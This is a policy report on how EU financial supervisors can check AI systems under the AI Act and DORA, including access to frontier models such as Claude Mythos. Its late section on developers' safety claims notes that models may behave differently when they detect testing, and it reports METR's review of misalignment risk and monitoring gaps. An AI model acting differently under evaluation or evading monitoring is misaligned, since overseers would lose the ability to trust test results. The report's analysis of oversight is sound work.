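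There is a good argument that building such tools still helps supervisors understand firms' AI, because staff who have seen their own language model invent an answer will ask better questions about a bank's. ecbwatch made this point about the ECB, and in a February 2026 speech the ECB said it was drawing on its own experience of supervisory technology. National supervisors can gain this experience too. According to the ECB slides, their experts join the teams that build the tools, working remotely for six to twelve months. This is an inexpensive way to train a specialist, but an authority with only one may find it hard to lend that person for that long.

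Supervisors' work with AI also takes time to produce results. In a summary that the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance published alongside its survey, World Bank staff noted that the authorities in emerging and developing economies with more advanced uses of generative AI had generally experimented with AI for six to eight years. The ECB set up its division for technology and innovation in supervision in 2020. A supervisor that starts in 2026 can use better models than the ECB could then, but its staff will have less experience of how models fail.

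### Where a supervisor could run a firm's model

Here, a test environment means a secure place where a supervisor's own staff can feed cases to a firm's AI system and record what it does. Supervisors and lawmakers use similar terms for other things. The ECB's Virtual Lab is a cloud workspace where supervisors and data scientists build prototypes of their own tools and reuse one another's work. Machado also mentioned sandboxes, where ECB teams can experiment safely. Both are for the ECB's own AI, and he did not describe either as a place to run a bank's AI.

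The AI Act uses "sandbox" in another sense, for a scheme in which firms develop and test new systems under an authority's guidance before launch. Each member state must take part in at least one. A financial supervisor that helps to run a sandbox will see some models early and can learn from them. But firms choose whether to apply, and those with something to hide are unlikely to do so. The scheme also does not require the authority to have testing software, since the firm can run the tests and show it the results.

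The ECB has the most developed tools but has not described an environment for testing banks' models. It has less need of one because it does not check compliance with the AI Act. The national supervisors that do check compliance are mostly smaller and have published less about their software. The authorities behind Project Noor, the prototype for running explanation techniques, are all outside the EU. EU testing facilities not run by financial supervisors might provide some of the missing capacity.

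Computing power is not the main obstacle. An ordinary laptop could score the hypothetical bank's 30,000 yearly applications in minutes. Testing a rented language model costs more. The 30,600 runs in the earlier example would cost about €460 if each used 3,000 tokens (the word fragments by which suppliers charge) at €5 per million. Repeating the test with ten different wordings of the prompt would cost about €4,600, less than a specialist's monthly pay.

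Most of the effort goes into preparation. The bank has to supply the model in a form that runs outside its own systems, with the same software versions, because small numerical differences can change a borderline result. The supervisor has to protect the applicants' personal data and keep records that would stand up in court if it orders a correction. It then has to repeat the work for the next bank, whose model will probably use different software. One well-run server might be enough for Estonia or Malta, but somebody would have to maintain it in the months between examinations.

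A supervisor could avoid some of this by leaving the model at the bank and sending it test cases over a remote connection. This is probably the most realistic option for a small authority, and it may be the only one for a language model that the bank rents. But the bank then controls which version of the model runs the test cases. The examiner can check for a substitute by including a few hundred past applications and comparing the results with the scores on file. If they differ, and the bank has not retrained the model since scoring them, the examiner is not testing the model that produced the original scores.

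## Reliance on firms' own assessments of high-risk systems

Even a supervisor with a good test environment would use it on only a few systems a year. For the rest, it has to rely on the developer's own assessment. EU lawmakers intended this reliance. No authority approves a credit-scoring or insurance-pricing system before a bank or insurer starts using it, and no outside body has to test it.

### How a system comes to count as compliant

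The provider of a high-risk system carries out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the AI Act's requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 43 sets out the procedure, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces its current text. Providers of credit-scoring and insurance-pricing systems use a procedure called internal control, which involves no outside assessor.

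Internal control, set out in Annex VI, has three steps, all carried out by the provider. It verifies that its quality-management system meets the Act's rules, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verifies that the way it designed, built and monitors the AI system matches that documentation.

Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system before anyone uses it, against metrics and thresholds that they define in advance. The hypothetical bank, with its five-point gap between men and women, could defend choosing either the 80% rule described earlier, which it would pass, or a maximum gap of three points, which it would fail.

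After the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking sole responsibility for the statement that the system meets the requirements. The provider then adds the CE marking and registers the system in the EU database. It must keep the declaration and the documentation available to authorities for ten years.

A provider has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. A bank could therefore describe monthly retraining in its original documentation and not reassess the model as long as it keeps to that plan. An examiner should read the plan closely, because it determines how long the first assessment remains valid.

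### Deciding that the strict rules do not apply

Under Article 6(3), a provider may conclude that a system used in a listed area is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm. The system might perform a narrow procedural task, for example, or only prepare an assessment that a person then makes. This exemption never covers profiling, meaning automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as their economic situation or reliability. Credit scoring does this, so the provider of a scoring model could hardly use the exemption.

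Other lending tools are harder to classify. Software that copies income figures from payslips into a form is probably exempt from the high-risk rules. A language model that summarises an applicant's file for a loan officer might be exempt if it only shortens the text, but not if it comments on how dependable the applicant seems. The provider makes that judgement first, and the supervisor may never review it.

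A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasons, register the system and show authorities the reasons on request. The original Act also required the register entry to include a short summary of those reasons and a list of the member states where the system was available. The European Parliament and Council deleted both requirements in 2026 to reduce firms' costs. The entry still includes the condition the provider relies on, but an Estonian examiner searching the register will not learn which exempted tools lenders use in Estonia, and will have to write to each provider for its reasons.

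A firm that concludes that its software is not AI, or does not fall under any listed use, has nothing to register. Some firms in Luxembourg's survey misclassified credit-scoring systems. If a firm made the same mistake after December 2027, the supervisor would have to find the system through its own inquiries.

The European Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but it issued a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on 19 May. According to the law firm William Fry, the draft treats scoring models for consumer loans and mortgages as high-risk whether the lender built them or bought them. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, reports that models for calculating capital requirements are normally outside the rules unless the bank also uses the same system to score people. That exception could bring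 many of these models under the rules, because banks must use their internal ratings when they approve credit. DLA Piper welcomed the draft but doubted that it would resolve many of the sector's difficulties.

Software vendors can also avoid the assessment for a time. According to the Omnibus's preamble, a provider that lawfully sold or supplied one unit of a system before the rules apply may keep supplying other units of the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design does not change. A vendor that sells its scoring software to one bank in November 2027 could therefore sell an identical version to 50 more banks in 2028 without a declaration of conformity for any of them.

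### What banks may fold into existing governance

Banks and insurers get further relief because financial law already regulates their internal governance. A financial institution that complies with those governance rules automatically meets most of the AI Act's duty to have a quality-management system, except for risk management, monitoring after launch and the reporting of serious incidents. Banks may keep their technical documentation and logs with the records that financial law requires. A bank that only uses a high-risk system also meets the AI Act's monitoring duty by following its governance rules.

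This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it means a bank can largely complete the first step of internal control by showing that its general governance is in order, including its procedures for testing and managing data. The requirements for the AI system itself, such as suitable training data and adequate accuracy, still apply in full. At a significant bank, the ECB knows the most about the quality of governance, but it still has no explicit legal basis for sharing that knowledge with the national authority that checks the AI system.

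In November 2025, the EBA published a duty-by-duty comparison of the AI Act with existing banking and payments law, concentrating on credit scoring, to see how well the two fit together. For example, the Act requires firms that use high-risk systems to monitor them, keep logs and report incidents. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* reports that the EBA matched these duties with banks' existing obligations to manage risks, keep records and report major ICT incidents under DORA.

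The EBA found no significant contradictions between the AI Act and financial law and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. But Vixio's *No Structural Conflict Between EU’s AI Act And Existing Regulation, EBA Concludes* (2025) reported that about a third of the comparison had no rating because financial law contained nothing comparable. Those gaps did not count against the EBA's conclusion, since a missing rule cannot conflict with the Act. They matter a good deal to a supervisor that wants to rely on banks' existing controls, because those controls were not designed to meet the AI Act duties that financial law lacks.

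The mapping also compared legal texts, not banks' practices. Only a few banks at the ECB's 2025 workshops had adapted their data standards to AI, although some were assessing their own compliance with the Act. The mapping did not cover insurers or the software houses that sell scoring systems to banks but are not subject to banking law.

### The missing standards

Harmonised standards should set out for providers what a good assessment involves. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to that standard meets the requirements it covers.

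European Parliament Research lists only one standard for high-risk systems as published. It covers quality management, and banks need it least because their governance rules already satisfy most of the quality-management duty. They have more need of the standards still to come on subjects such as data, bias and accuracy. Until those are published, the hypothetical bank and its supervisor have no agreed answer to whether a five-point gap is acceptable.

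If no standards or substitute specifications exist for some biometric systems, such as those that identify people remotely, the provider must bring in a notified body, an outside testing organisation that a government has approved. A credit-scoring provider may assess its own system whether or not standards exist, so late standards make its assessment less reliable without adding any outside check.

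The Commission can write its own common specifications if standards do not arrive within a reasonable time. It must also publish guidance on monitoring AI systems after launch, including a template, by 2 September 2027. The credit-scoring rules apply three months later, so firms will have to design much of their monitoring before they see the template.

### From vendor to bank to supervisor

A supervisor can follow a self-assessment most easily when a bank builds its own model, because the developers, the validation team and the documents are all inside the bank. Many smaller lenders buy a system instead, in which case the lender sees less of it than the vendor does, and the supervisor sees less than the lender.

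| Party | What it has normally tested | What the next party can check |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of data or an underlying model | Its own product, in general use | The software house sees what their contract allows |
| Software house (provider) | Accuracy and bias on its own test data, against its own thresholds | The bank sees the instructions for use and the scores of its own applicants |
| Bank (deployer) | Sometimes the system's results on its own customers | The supervisor can demand records, documentation and data |

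The software house must have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council added fines for breaking this rule. The bank gets less information than the software house. The instructions for use must state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people, but the Act does not give an ordinary deployer the right to see the full technical documentation.

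The figures in those instructions may also be a poor guide to results at any one bank. Suppose a vendor tests its software on applicants from ten lenders of equal size. The gap in approval rates between men and women is 0.2 percentage points at nine of them and 8 points at the tenth, so the pooled gap is about 1 point. The vendor can truthfully report a small gap, and the tenth lender will not know it has a problem unless it tests its own decisions.

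Before using a credit-scoring or insurance-pricing system, a bank or insurer must assess its effects on fundamental rights, as Smuha's summary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* (2025) notes. The firm must also send the results to the market surveillance authority, so the supervisor receives them without having to ask. The assessment covers who might be harmed, how the firm will oversee the system and what it will do if something goes wrong, but it does not have to include test results. A supervisor can use it to find out which systems firms use and to notice careless lenders, but would learn little about whether the scores are fair.

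### Is self-assessment good enough?

The practical case for self-assessment is strong. The people who built a model know its data and weak points better than outsiders do. Banks have long had validation teams that are separate from the developers, and internal auditors who check both. The declaration makes one firm legally responsible, and supervisors can concentrate on a sample of systems. Outside assessors would need the same scarce specialists as supervisors, and would have their own conflict of interest because the provider would pay them.

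Another argument for self-assessment, that there are too many systems to check in advance, is weaker for credit scoring. The counts from Luxembourg and the ECB's workshops are low enough for supervisors to examine every AI credit-scoring system before launch, unless logistic regression counts as AI.

The main objection to self-assessment is that the firm decides whether the rules apply, what to test and how strictly, and benefits from a favourable result. This matters even when the firm is honest. For example, a small lender with too few older applicants for a reliable test could find no gap between age groups and declare its system compliant in good faith.

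The Act allows the Commission to require outside assessment of these systems later. In deciding whether to do so, it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The Commission would have to start almost from nothing, because the Omnibus's list of uses for which notified bodies can seek approval has no category for credit scoring.

### What supervisors found in banks' capital models

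Banks' internal capital models are the best available evidence on how far supervisors can trust firms' own assessments. These models are subject to stronger controls than those in the AI Act. A supervisor must approve the model before the bank uses it, and the bank must have it independently validated and audited.

Between 2016 and 2021, ECB Banking Supervision and the national supervisors re-examined many of these models in the targeted review of internal models. They carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 significant banks and found more than 5,000 shortcomings. The ECB's decisions raised the banks' risk-weighted assets, the total on which capital requirements are based, by about €275 billion, or 12% for the models concerned. At the basic 8% requirement, the increase meant about €22 billion of extra capital.

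Not all of the increase came from mistakes. Some banks had applied national rules that the ECB wanted to harmonise, and the ECB added temporary surcharges until banks fixed their models. The ECB concluded that banks could keep using internal models, so the review supports self-assessment followed by thorough checks. But it found thousands of faults in models that supervisors had already approved, at banks with some of the best validation teams in Europe. AI credit-scoring systems will come into use without that approval, often at smaller lenders.

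Incentives also differ between capital models and scoring models. A bank that underestimates risk in its capital model saves money directly, which may explain part of what the ECB found. A lender gains less from an unfair scoring model and may even lose good customers. But errors in a capital model eventually show up as unexpected losses for the bank, while the harm from a scoring model's wrongful rejections falls on the applicants.

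If each of the review's 200 investigations had taken 960 hours, the figure assumed earlier for one credit-scoring system, the total would have been 192,000 hours. That is about six times the annual hours the German government has allotted to BaFin for the AI Act. The true total was probably higher, because investigators had to check long histories of defaults and losses as well as the models.

Capital supervision also has a check that takes less work and that the AI Act lacks. Every year, EU banks run their models on common sets of exposures, and the EBA and national supervisors look for unusually low results. Supervisors could do the same with credit scoring by asking each lender to score the same few thousand invented applicants, arranged in pairs that differ only in age or sex. The results would show which lenders' models treat otherwise identical applicants differently, and the supervisor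 could send its specialists to those lenders first. The test would not measure accuracy, because there would be no repayments to compare the scores with.

### Demanding data, access and code

A supervisor that decides to check a declaration has considerable legal powers. Providers must supply the documentation needed to show compliance, in an EU language the authority easily understands, along with any logs they control. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU that holds copies of key documents. Supervisors also have the general powers of market surveillance authorities, such as inspecting without notice and buying products under a cover identity. An examiner could buy a vendor's software this way and test it without the vendor preparing for the test.

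Firms must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, but six months would be too short to compare scores with repayments. Financial record-keeping rules may require firms to keep logs longer, and an examiner should check this before the lender deletes anything.

Tests for ethnic bias are harder to supervise. The Omnibus lets providers and users of high-risk systems process specially protected data, such as ethnicity, when they cannot find or correct bias any other way. But they must not let other parties access the data, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias. The Omnibus does not specify how these limits fit with supervisors' right to see testing data. Once a bank has deleted the data, it could be unable to prove that its test was sound, and a poor test would be just as hard to detect. A supervisor that wants to judge such a test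 may need to agree the method with the bank beforehand.

Source code is the hardest item to obtain, but for a scoring model it may not be what the examiner needs. The code that trains a gradient-boosting model can be a few dozen lines that call a free public library. An applicant's result depends on the fitted model, which consists of several hundred trees and their thresholds. The Act expressly lets notified bodies request the trained model and its parameters as a last resort, but the matching rule for supervisors mentions only source code. To get the trained model, supervisors would probably have to rely on their general power to obtain technical information and access to a product's software.

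An examiner who asks only for "the model" might receive a description of it. A lawyer can draft the request, but the supervisor needs a modeller to specify that it covers the fitted model and the steps that prepare its input data.

Supervisors cannot always avoid this work. Under Article 77, a body that protects fundamental rights, such as a national equality body, can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of a high-risk system if the documentation does not settle whether the law has been broken. The authority must then do so within a reasonable time. Under the Omnibus, these bodies also request documents from the authority, which may have to obtain them from the bank. One complaint about a lender could therefore oblige a small financial supervisor to arrange a test that none of its staff can run.

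## Frontier models and their developers' safety claims

When a bank rents a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, the model runs on computers belonging to its developer or a cloud company. The bank sends it text and gets text back, so it cannot give an examiner the model itself. The examiner can test the replies, but the bank and its supervisor mostly have to rely on the developer's own documents to learn how the developer trained the model or how easily an attacker can manipulate it.

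Banks use models from only a few developers. In the Cambridge survey, 69% of respondents and 76% of firms relied on OpenAI, according to Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns*. Just over half used Google's models and a little over a third used Anthropic's. A mistake in one developer's safety documents could therefore mislead supervisors in many countries at once. The survey report noted that regulators hold financial firms responsible for harm from AI they buy, but this principle is harder to apply when an outside vendor runs a system that acts on its own.

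### What a national supervisor can see

The bank's contract is the easiest document for a supervisor to get. DORA requires certain terms in every technology contract a financial firm signs, such as where the supplier will process data and how it will help after an incident. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also let the bank and its supervisor inspect and audit the supplier. An assistant that drafts internal emails would not normally support such a function, so its contract may not include audit rights. Many banks rent models through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft and depend on that company to secure audit rights from the developer.

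An audit of this kind mostly covers premises, records and security. The auditor could find out whether the developer keeps customers' data separate and has working backups, but would learn little about how the model treats loan applicants.

Developers also publish safety documents. A system card, which usually comes out with a new model, reports the developer's tests for dangerous abilities and for unwanted behaviour such as deceiving users. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it assesses how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. These documents are free and often detailed, but they concentrate on extreme dangers, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A bank examiner is more likely to need to know how often the model misreads an Estonian payslip, and few system cards would help with that. The developer also chooses the tests and decides which results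 to publish.

The AI Act requires developers to keep technical documentation, beyond what they publish, for the AI Office and national authorities, and to give a shorter version to companies that build the model into their own systems. A bank that builds a customer assistant on another company's model should receive the shorter version, but a bank that buys a finished assistant from a software company has no right to it, because the software company is the one building on the model. Under the Commission's 2025 code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed, national authorities request the fuller documentation through the AI Office.

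### What the AI Office can demand

The EU AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand a developer's technical documentation, including the results of the developer's own tests. If that is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the office is investigating a risk that could affect the whole EU, it can evaluate the model itself. It may appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code. It can then ask the developer to fix a problem or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

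Developers of the most capable models have extra duties. They must test their models, including by simulating attacks on them, reduce the serious risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The AI Office can therefore learn much more about Claude or GPT than any bank that uses them.

A national authority can draw on these powers only in some cases. Suppose a bank uses a rented model to assess loan applicants, which makes the bank's system high-risk, and the model's developer refuses to explain how the model handles certain documents. If the authority has made all appropriate efforts to get this information and cannot finish its investigation without it, the authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The office must then supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. The procedure for products that a developer builds on its own model is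 much slower, because the office has four months just to say whether it will act.

The office decides what is relevant, though, and must protect the developer's trade secrets. The 30-day procedure also covers only high-risk systems. If the same bank uses the same model to answer customers' questions, the authority has no right to a reply and depends on the office's willingness to help. Since the credit-scoring rules do not start until December 2027, financial supervisors have had little occasion to use the procedure.

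### The release of Claude Mythos

Events in 2026 tested how much European authorities could learn about a frontier model when its developer, or the developer's government, restricted access. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as better than most human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not put the model on general sale. Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026) reported that the company gave access to partners in its Project Glasswing programme and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank Anthropic had publicly named, although Bank of America was also testing the model.

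European supervisors had to start from second-hand information. By mid-April, ECB supervisors were gathering what they could about the model to ask banks how prepared they were, according to Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026). In early May, ECB president Christine Lagarde said the ECB was studying defences but was at a disadvantage because it had no access to the model, according to The Standard's *ECB urges banks to quickly prepare for AI assisted cyberattacks*.

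The Bundesbank complained more loudly. Its president, Joachim Nagel, said on 21 April that all relevant institutions should have access to Mythos, to avoid distorting competition, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). Michael Theurer, who is responsible for banking supervision there, wanted the Commission and European governments to make an official request to Anthropic or the United States, according to it-daily's *Banks worried*.

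In late April, people familiar with the plans told Reuters that European banks might get access to Mythos within days or weeks. On 13 May Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, said that euro-area banks still had none. Free Malaysia Today's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026) quoted him as adding, "Lack of access is not an excuse for inaction." He had a point, because banks can install overdue patches and replace obsolete systems without Mythos. But large US banks were by then rushing to fix scores of weaknesses that the model had found, and European banks could not use it to search their own systems.

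Authorities without access to the model had to rely on Anthropic's own account. The company agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, whose chair is the governor of the Bank of England, according to Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026). It did not attend a 6 May European Parliament session on the model because it was invited at short notice, according to Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*.

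Some of the delay came from the European side. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Glasswing. But the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, and ENISA had no active access when the offer became public. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* also describes negotiations over secure access. It was also unclear how much access Anthropic could have to EU systems when European bodies used the model, as heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported.

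### The US order and what followed

On 12 June, Anthropic disabled its newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a US export control directive, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that Washington had told the company to bar foreign nationals from using them, and that Anthropic shut them down worldwide and called the order disproportionate. About 200 organisations already had the older Mythos Preview. Some kept access, including the US companies Cisco and Dragos, while others, including ENISA, lost it, according to Constantin (2026) in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

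Two weeks later the US government let Anthropic supply some trusted US firms again, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The government lifted the remaining restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June, Techzine reported, but Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US organisations.

Fable 5 had been more widely available than Mythos, so a European bank could have built a customer assistant on it and then lost that assistant for 18 days because of a decision in Washington. A supervisor can prepare for this without understanding the model, by asking the bank which other model would take over and when the bank last tested the switch.

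In mid-July Anthropic said it had begun supplying Mythos 5 to organisations outside the United States. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September. ENISA did not receive Mythos 5.1, then the newest version. Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

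| Organisation | Spring 2026 | After the US order of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Large US banks | Two tested Mythos Preview from the start, and others joined later | US government approved trusted US organisations from late June |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tested Mythos Preview | Did not have Mythos 5.1 in September |
| Large British banks | Reports of access soon | No date for access in mid-July |
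| Euro-area banks | No access in mid-May | Anthropic began supplying Mythos 5 outside the US in July |
| ECB | No access in early May | No public announcement of access |
| ENISA | An offer, but no active access in early June | Mythos 5 by September, but not 5.1 |

In May, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office's powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. ENISA's access instead followed discussions between the Commission and Anthropic, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026). The AI Office's powers may have helped in those talks, but their reach is uncertain. *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), a note from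 the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the whole EU financial system, describes the AI Act as covering a general-purpose model once its developer places it on the EU market or people use its output in the EU. A developer that kept a model out of Europe entirely might avoid both conditions, which would weaken the office's power to obtain access.

ENISA can pass on what it learns, but it does not supervise banks. The Commission and ENISA are also preparing a plan for structured access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. Financial supervisors would gain more if some of their own specialists could use the platform.

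### The June warning and the ECB's letter

The European Systemic Risk Board (2026) also issued a formal warning, *Warning on systemic cyber risks*, which it adopted on 25 June and published on 7 July. It had raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to CMS's *ESRB*.

The warning is mainly about how little time banks may have to patch flaws. A software company usually gets about 90 days to fix a flaw before the person who found it makes it public. Human experts used to need days or weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack, but a frontier model can do it in minutes or hours. Banks normally test patches before installing them because a faulty patch can cause an outage. If many urgent patches arrive together, a bank may have to choose between leaving flaws open and installing patches with less testing.

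The European Systemic Risk Board warned that frontier models weaken the financial system's resilience in four areas. One is authorities' ability to adjust their stress tests, crisis preparations and expectations of firms as models improve. The board's note adds that authorities may have to build expertise and adapt their tools. The board did not estimate how much expertise they have now or name the countries that lack it. Its warnings, unlike its formal recommendations, do not oblige authorities to report what they did in response.

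The board was more specific about differences between countries. Most leading developers are outside the EU, and France's Mistral is the only prominent one headquartered in it. Before the June order, access to frontier models went first to mainly US institutions and later to some in the EU, though not in every member state. The board wanted the Union and its member states to get timely and proportionate access to new models, and warned that limiting access to selected countries or types of institution would fragment the single market. Large banks in a few capitals are the most likely to get any early access, so selective access matters most to small member states.

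The third part of its argument concerned less well-equipped firms. Software licences, specialist staff and dealing with regulators cost a small bank nearly as much as a large one, and small supervisors have the same problem.

Some of the board's best evidence came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which by the note's estimate would take a person about 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 completed about 11 steps (34%) on average. By mid-2026 the newest models could complete all 32. The board acknowledged that there were few data on what the models do in real attacks, though the available data were consistent with the test results.

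On the day the board published its warning, Claudia Buch, chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of the significant banks. In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), she asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October, with concrete measures, resources, responsibilities and deadlines. In the short term, banks should patch faster, monitor their systems better, and check that their suppliers can keep up. In the longer term, they should replace outdated technology and improve their ability to recover from attacks.

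The ECB will discuss each plan with the bank, compare the plans across banks, and share its conclusions with the significant banks. It moved the deadline for its annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 to free up banks' technical staff. The delay is probably sensible, but supervisors will get their regular data on banks' technology five months later, in the year when they most need it.

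The ECB can order a bank to draw up a plan, but it cannot supply the tool to help carry it out. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* made a similar point about DORA, which lets supervisors require penetration tests but does not guarantee banks access to the models they would want for those tests. Angeloni (2026) argued in *AI's Cyber Threat Demands a European Response* that the ECB and national supervisors should treat AI as a way to strengthen banks' defences as well as a systemic risk. Banks that cannot get the strongest models can only partly use AI to strengthen their defences.

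The ECB's letter did not cover less significant banks. The European Supervisory Authorities' *The ESAs support ESRB warning on systemic cyber risks* (2026) invited national supervisors to take the warning into account in their own work. On 31 July the three authorities then published *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), a statement for all financial firms with examples of how to prevent, detect and manage AI-assisted attacks. Its annex adds no requirements, and firms may take their size and risks into account. So whether the €8 billion bank from earlier sections has to write an action plan depends on its national supervisor.

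### DORA's oversight of critical suppliers

DORA gives the European Supervisory Authorities direct oversight of technology suppliers they designate as critical, based partly on how many financial firms depend on a supplier for important functions and how hard it would be to switch. One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each supplier, working through joint examination teams with national supervisors. The lead overseer can demand information, inspect premises and make recommendations. If a supplier withholds information, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. Suppliers can decline to follow a recommendation, but as a last resort a national supervisor can order a bank to suspend or end its use of the service.

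The authorities published the first list of critical suppliers in November 2025. It included 19 companies, among them the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. A widely used supplier may not qualify as critical, because a bank that uses OpenAI's models for drafting and customer support may not depend on them for an important function, and may rent them from Microsoft. The authorities update the list every year, so they could add a developer as banks move AI into more important work.

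The overseers can still reach part of the AI supply chain. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop their own models and also sell other developers' models through their clouds. Banks must keep registers of their technology contracts, which show supervisors where the dependencies are. But the European Systemic Risk Board warned that these registers may miss suppliers further down the chain, and that some firms do not have to keep one.

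According to the July statement, the overseers asked relevant critical suppliers how they identify and reduce the risks from frontier models and how they use the models for defence. They used the answers to help set priorities for the 2027 oversight plan. They have also started to add AI risks to their examination method, and expect examinations in 2027 to assess how ready suppliers are for AI-assisted attacks. An overseer could therefore find that a cloud company patches its servers too slowly. The plan does not mention examining whether the models those companies sell are accurate, or whether their developers' safety claims are true.

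### How reliable developers' claims are

The UK institute's own test confirmed Anthropic's claims about what Mythos could do, which matters because a company that sells AI has a reason to exaggerate its model's abilities. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos AI model triggers global cyber risk review* reports that Mythos was the first model the institute had tested that completed the 32-step attack. The weaknesses that US banks found with the model also support the claims.

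Claims that a model is safe are hard to confirm because a tester has to show that something will not happen. If a model behaves well in n independent trials, a tester can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 3/n of the time. Ruling out a fault that appears once in a million uses, with the same confidence, would take about three million clean runs that resemble real use. A model might also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Developers therefore support their safety claims partly with arguments, such as that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm or that monitoring would catch it.

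In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined one such argument in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, but it credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

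A safety argument based on a model's limited ability gets weaker as models become more capable. A supervisor that read Anthropic's conclusion in July could not safely apply it to the models the company introduced in November.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A national supervisor has only the public report, so one that relied on it would probably have overestimated how good the monitoring was. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding the examples, such as security, but readers of the public report could not correct for the omission.

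Outside evaluators have since gained better terms. On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees', and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited publication rights. In mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, each within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

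These terms give outsiders a much closer look at a frontier developer than any European financial supervisor has. But the evaluators' access rests on agreements with the companies they evaluate, whereas a bank examiner works for an authority that can fine the bank, and the bank cannot end the arrangement. If OpenAI requests a delay for ordinary commercial reasons, a bank could also sign a contract for a model before the evaluator's findings come out.

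### Does Britain's institute make a difference?

Britain has a government team that can run frontier models and publish what it finds, a capability the EU was still trying to match in 2026. British financial authorities can start from that team's work. Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that on 15 May the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority warned that frontier models were already better, faster and cheaper than a skilled human attacker. An EU supervisor could have read the team's public results, but could not have asked it to run a further test with the supervisor's own banks in mind.

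Although the institute had access to Mythos, very few banks in Britain did in July, and most of those were UK arms of US lenders, according to a report carried by Euronext. The institute had not received Mythos 5.1 by September, so its access appears to depend on the developer's cooperation, and perhaps on the US government's. An EU country that set up a similar institute would have the same weakness, but the AI Office can use legal powers for any model on the EU market.

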